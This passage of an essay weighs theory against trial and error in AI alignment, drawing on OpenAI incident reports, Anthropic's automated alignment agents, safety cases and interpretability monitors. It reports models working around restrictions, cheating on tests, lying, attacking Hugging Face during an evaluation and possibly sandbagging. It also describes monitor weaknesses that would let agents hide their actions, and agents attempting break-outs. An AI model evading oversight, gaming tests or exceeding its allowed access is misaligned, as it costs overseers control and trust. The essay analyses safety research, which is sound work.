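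Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers down to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors meant to warn of any failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think OceanGate would have known which readings were dangerous if it had had a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. They say AI developers are also taking measurements they don't know how to interpret.

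But OceanGate's director of marine operations had warned senior managers in January 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that sensors weren't enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned it for flaws, and the company fired him. He saw the danger without a mature theory, and the managers who ignored his warning might have ignored a better theory too.

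In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who try to solve alignment directly usually end up looking for a much better understanding of intelligence. They don't think companies can leave this research to AI, because a system able to do it would also be able to deceive its developers, who couldn't tell a real solution from a trap. They believe people could eventually develop the science, but they want the race to superintelligence to stop first.

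Much of this depends on their belief that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone. If they're right, nobody can learn to align one by trial and error. But that wouldn't mean developers need a theory of intelligence to make today's models safer.

Kelly makes a weaker claim in his essay on The Technium. He says developers may need to know what thinking should look like inside a model before they can give it core values as well as rules. He calls the present approach "unscientific trial and error". He presents his claim as a conjecture and doesn't explain why trial and error could instil rules but not values.

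### The case for measuring and fixing

Developers have stated the opposite view. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company takes small steps and keeps testing, instead of working backwards from imagined end states. But it concedes that lessons from one model may not hold for a model trained differently. This is important, since trial and error helped Cornish engineers partly because each new engine was much like the last.

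OpenAI described an example of the method in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, in July 2026. Its employees had been using a model built to work for a very long time on one problem. When the model ran into restrictions, it sometimes looked for ways around them, which the company's tests for shorter tasks hadn't revealed. OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless by itself.

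OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the next several weeks. Its engineers had found a partial explanation, that the model was losing track of its instructions, which helped them even though they learned nothing from it about intelligence in general. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, and the replay covered only failures it already knew about.

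Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic for similar reasons. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that nobody could be sure alignment methods would keep working as developers did much more reinforcement learning. Some early results were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike nevertheless thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one of his colleagues agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks the hardest part is still to come.

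Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He believes it could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and a lot of investment in safety. That would be a large improvement, but 7 percent is still far above the crash risk regulators would accept for an airliner.

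### What happened when developers tried it

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do much of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the share of the possible improvement that they achieved on each:

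share = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 has made half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues calculated this share for each of *n* benchmarks, multiplied the shares together and took the *n*th root. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53, but this method gives 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the benchmarks.

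The agents reduced all ten problems. Their methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked in longer simulated conversations. The agents relied on known techniques more than on theory. To reduce flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user.

The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In two sets of runs on flattery, the agents achieved only 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

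Developers can therefore reduce a safety failure in much the same way as they raise a capability score, but only if it has good tests. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work on if nobody has written a benchmark for a failure. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. This would be an empirical substitute for a theory, and it would probably be least reliable for the unprecedented failures that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

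Ordinary testing has also stopped a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back. The tests found this problem before the model reached the public, though nobody knows what other problems they missed.

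The July incident is harder to fit into the optimistic account. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Scoring a model on exam questions can't hurt anyone, but agents that can break into computers may do so during a test, so developers can no longer assume that testing them is harmless.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment work and security. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes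 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked this.

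OpenAI's engineers could restrict networks and repair software without a theory of intelligence. But they made some of these repairs only after something had gone wrong, and no one can tell from the repairs how many weaknesses remain. Because people could recover from the incidents of 2026, those incidents are good evidence that developers can learn by trial and error from recoverable failures, but no evidence that they could learn the same way from an irreversible one.

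### What would a safety case need?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI doubts that AI developers can soon match the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

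OpenAI's first guidelines are practical. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether they recognise when they are being tested, isolate them from other systems and keep records that nobody can alter. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its plans if training punished it for writing them down. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

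A safety case concerns one system in one use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise asks developers to explain why their own systems are safe enough. Engineers can make a case for an aircraft without a theory that covers birds and bees, although they do need aerodynamics. How much theory AI developers need depends on the kind of argument they make. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four:

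| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe |

Developers can argue for inability by testing what a model can do, without knowing why it can't do more. This argument gets weaker as models improve. To argue for control, developers need to understand their own security and have a good estimate of the model's abilities.

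Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because the developer has to predict what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested. The models fine-tuned to write insecure code became malicious in general, which shows why good results in training aren't enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI systems on research that people can check, in the hope that they also do well on research that people can't. To rely on this, developers would have to predict how the training generalises, which requires a theory of learning. Deferring to advisers requires the same knowledge about them.

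OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, alignment matters more. So the company most needs an argument from trustworthiness when it releases a model.

In 2024, Anthropic imagined an even harder case, in which developers can't rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A reassuring test result then means little unless the developers have another way to tell whether the model was trying, possibly by examining its internal workings.

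### What can interpretability supply?

Developers already use some knowledge of what happens inside models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token it writes. The simplest such classifier calculates a weighted sum of numbers inside the model and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. A program sets the weights so that the sum is high for examples of bad behaviour and low for ordinary ones.

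Even a classifier that raised only one false alarm per million tokens would raise 1,000 in a billion. At OpenAI, automated systems therefore review the model's actions and any available reasoning before people get involved. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

These classifiers have an advantage over *Titan*'s sensors, because developers can set the alarm using many known failures. They may still miss a failure unlike any of those. Wang's team went further with the "toxic persona" feature, because they changed it and saw the model's behaviour change. But finding one feature that causes deception doesn't show that the model has no other way to deceive. To support an argument from trustworthiness, interpretability researchers would have to show that they had found everything that matters, and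 they can't do that yet.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, as long as it reflects what the model is really doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed each threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough and, for the first threshold, that people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

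They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without predicting text any better, and so stay within a limit based on perplexity.

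Altman and Brockman accept much of the asymmetry argument, since they expect that developers will be able to build systems people don't understand well enough to control. But they first want evidence about whether people can monitor a particular model, and developers could provide that evidence without a general theory of intelligence.
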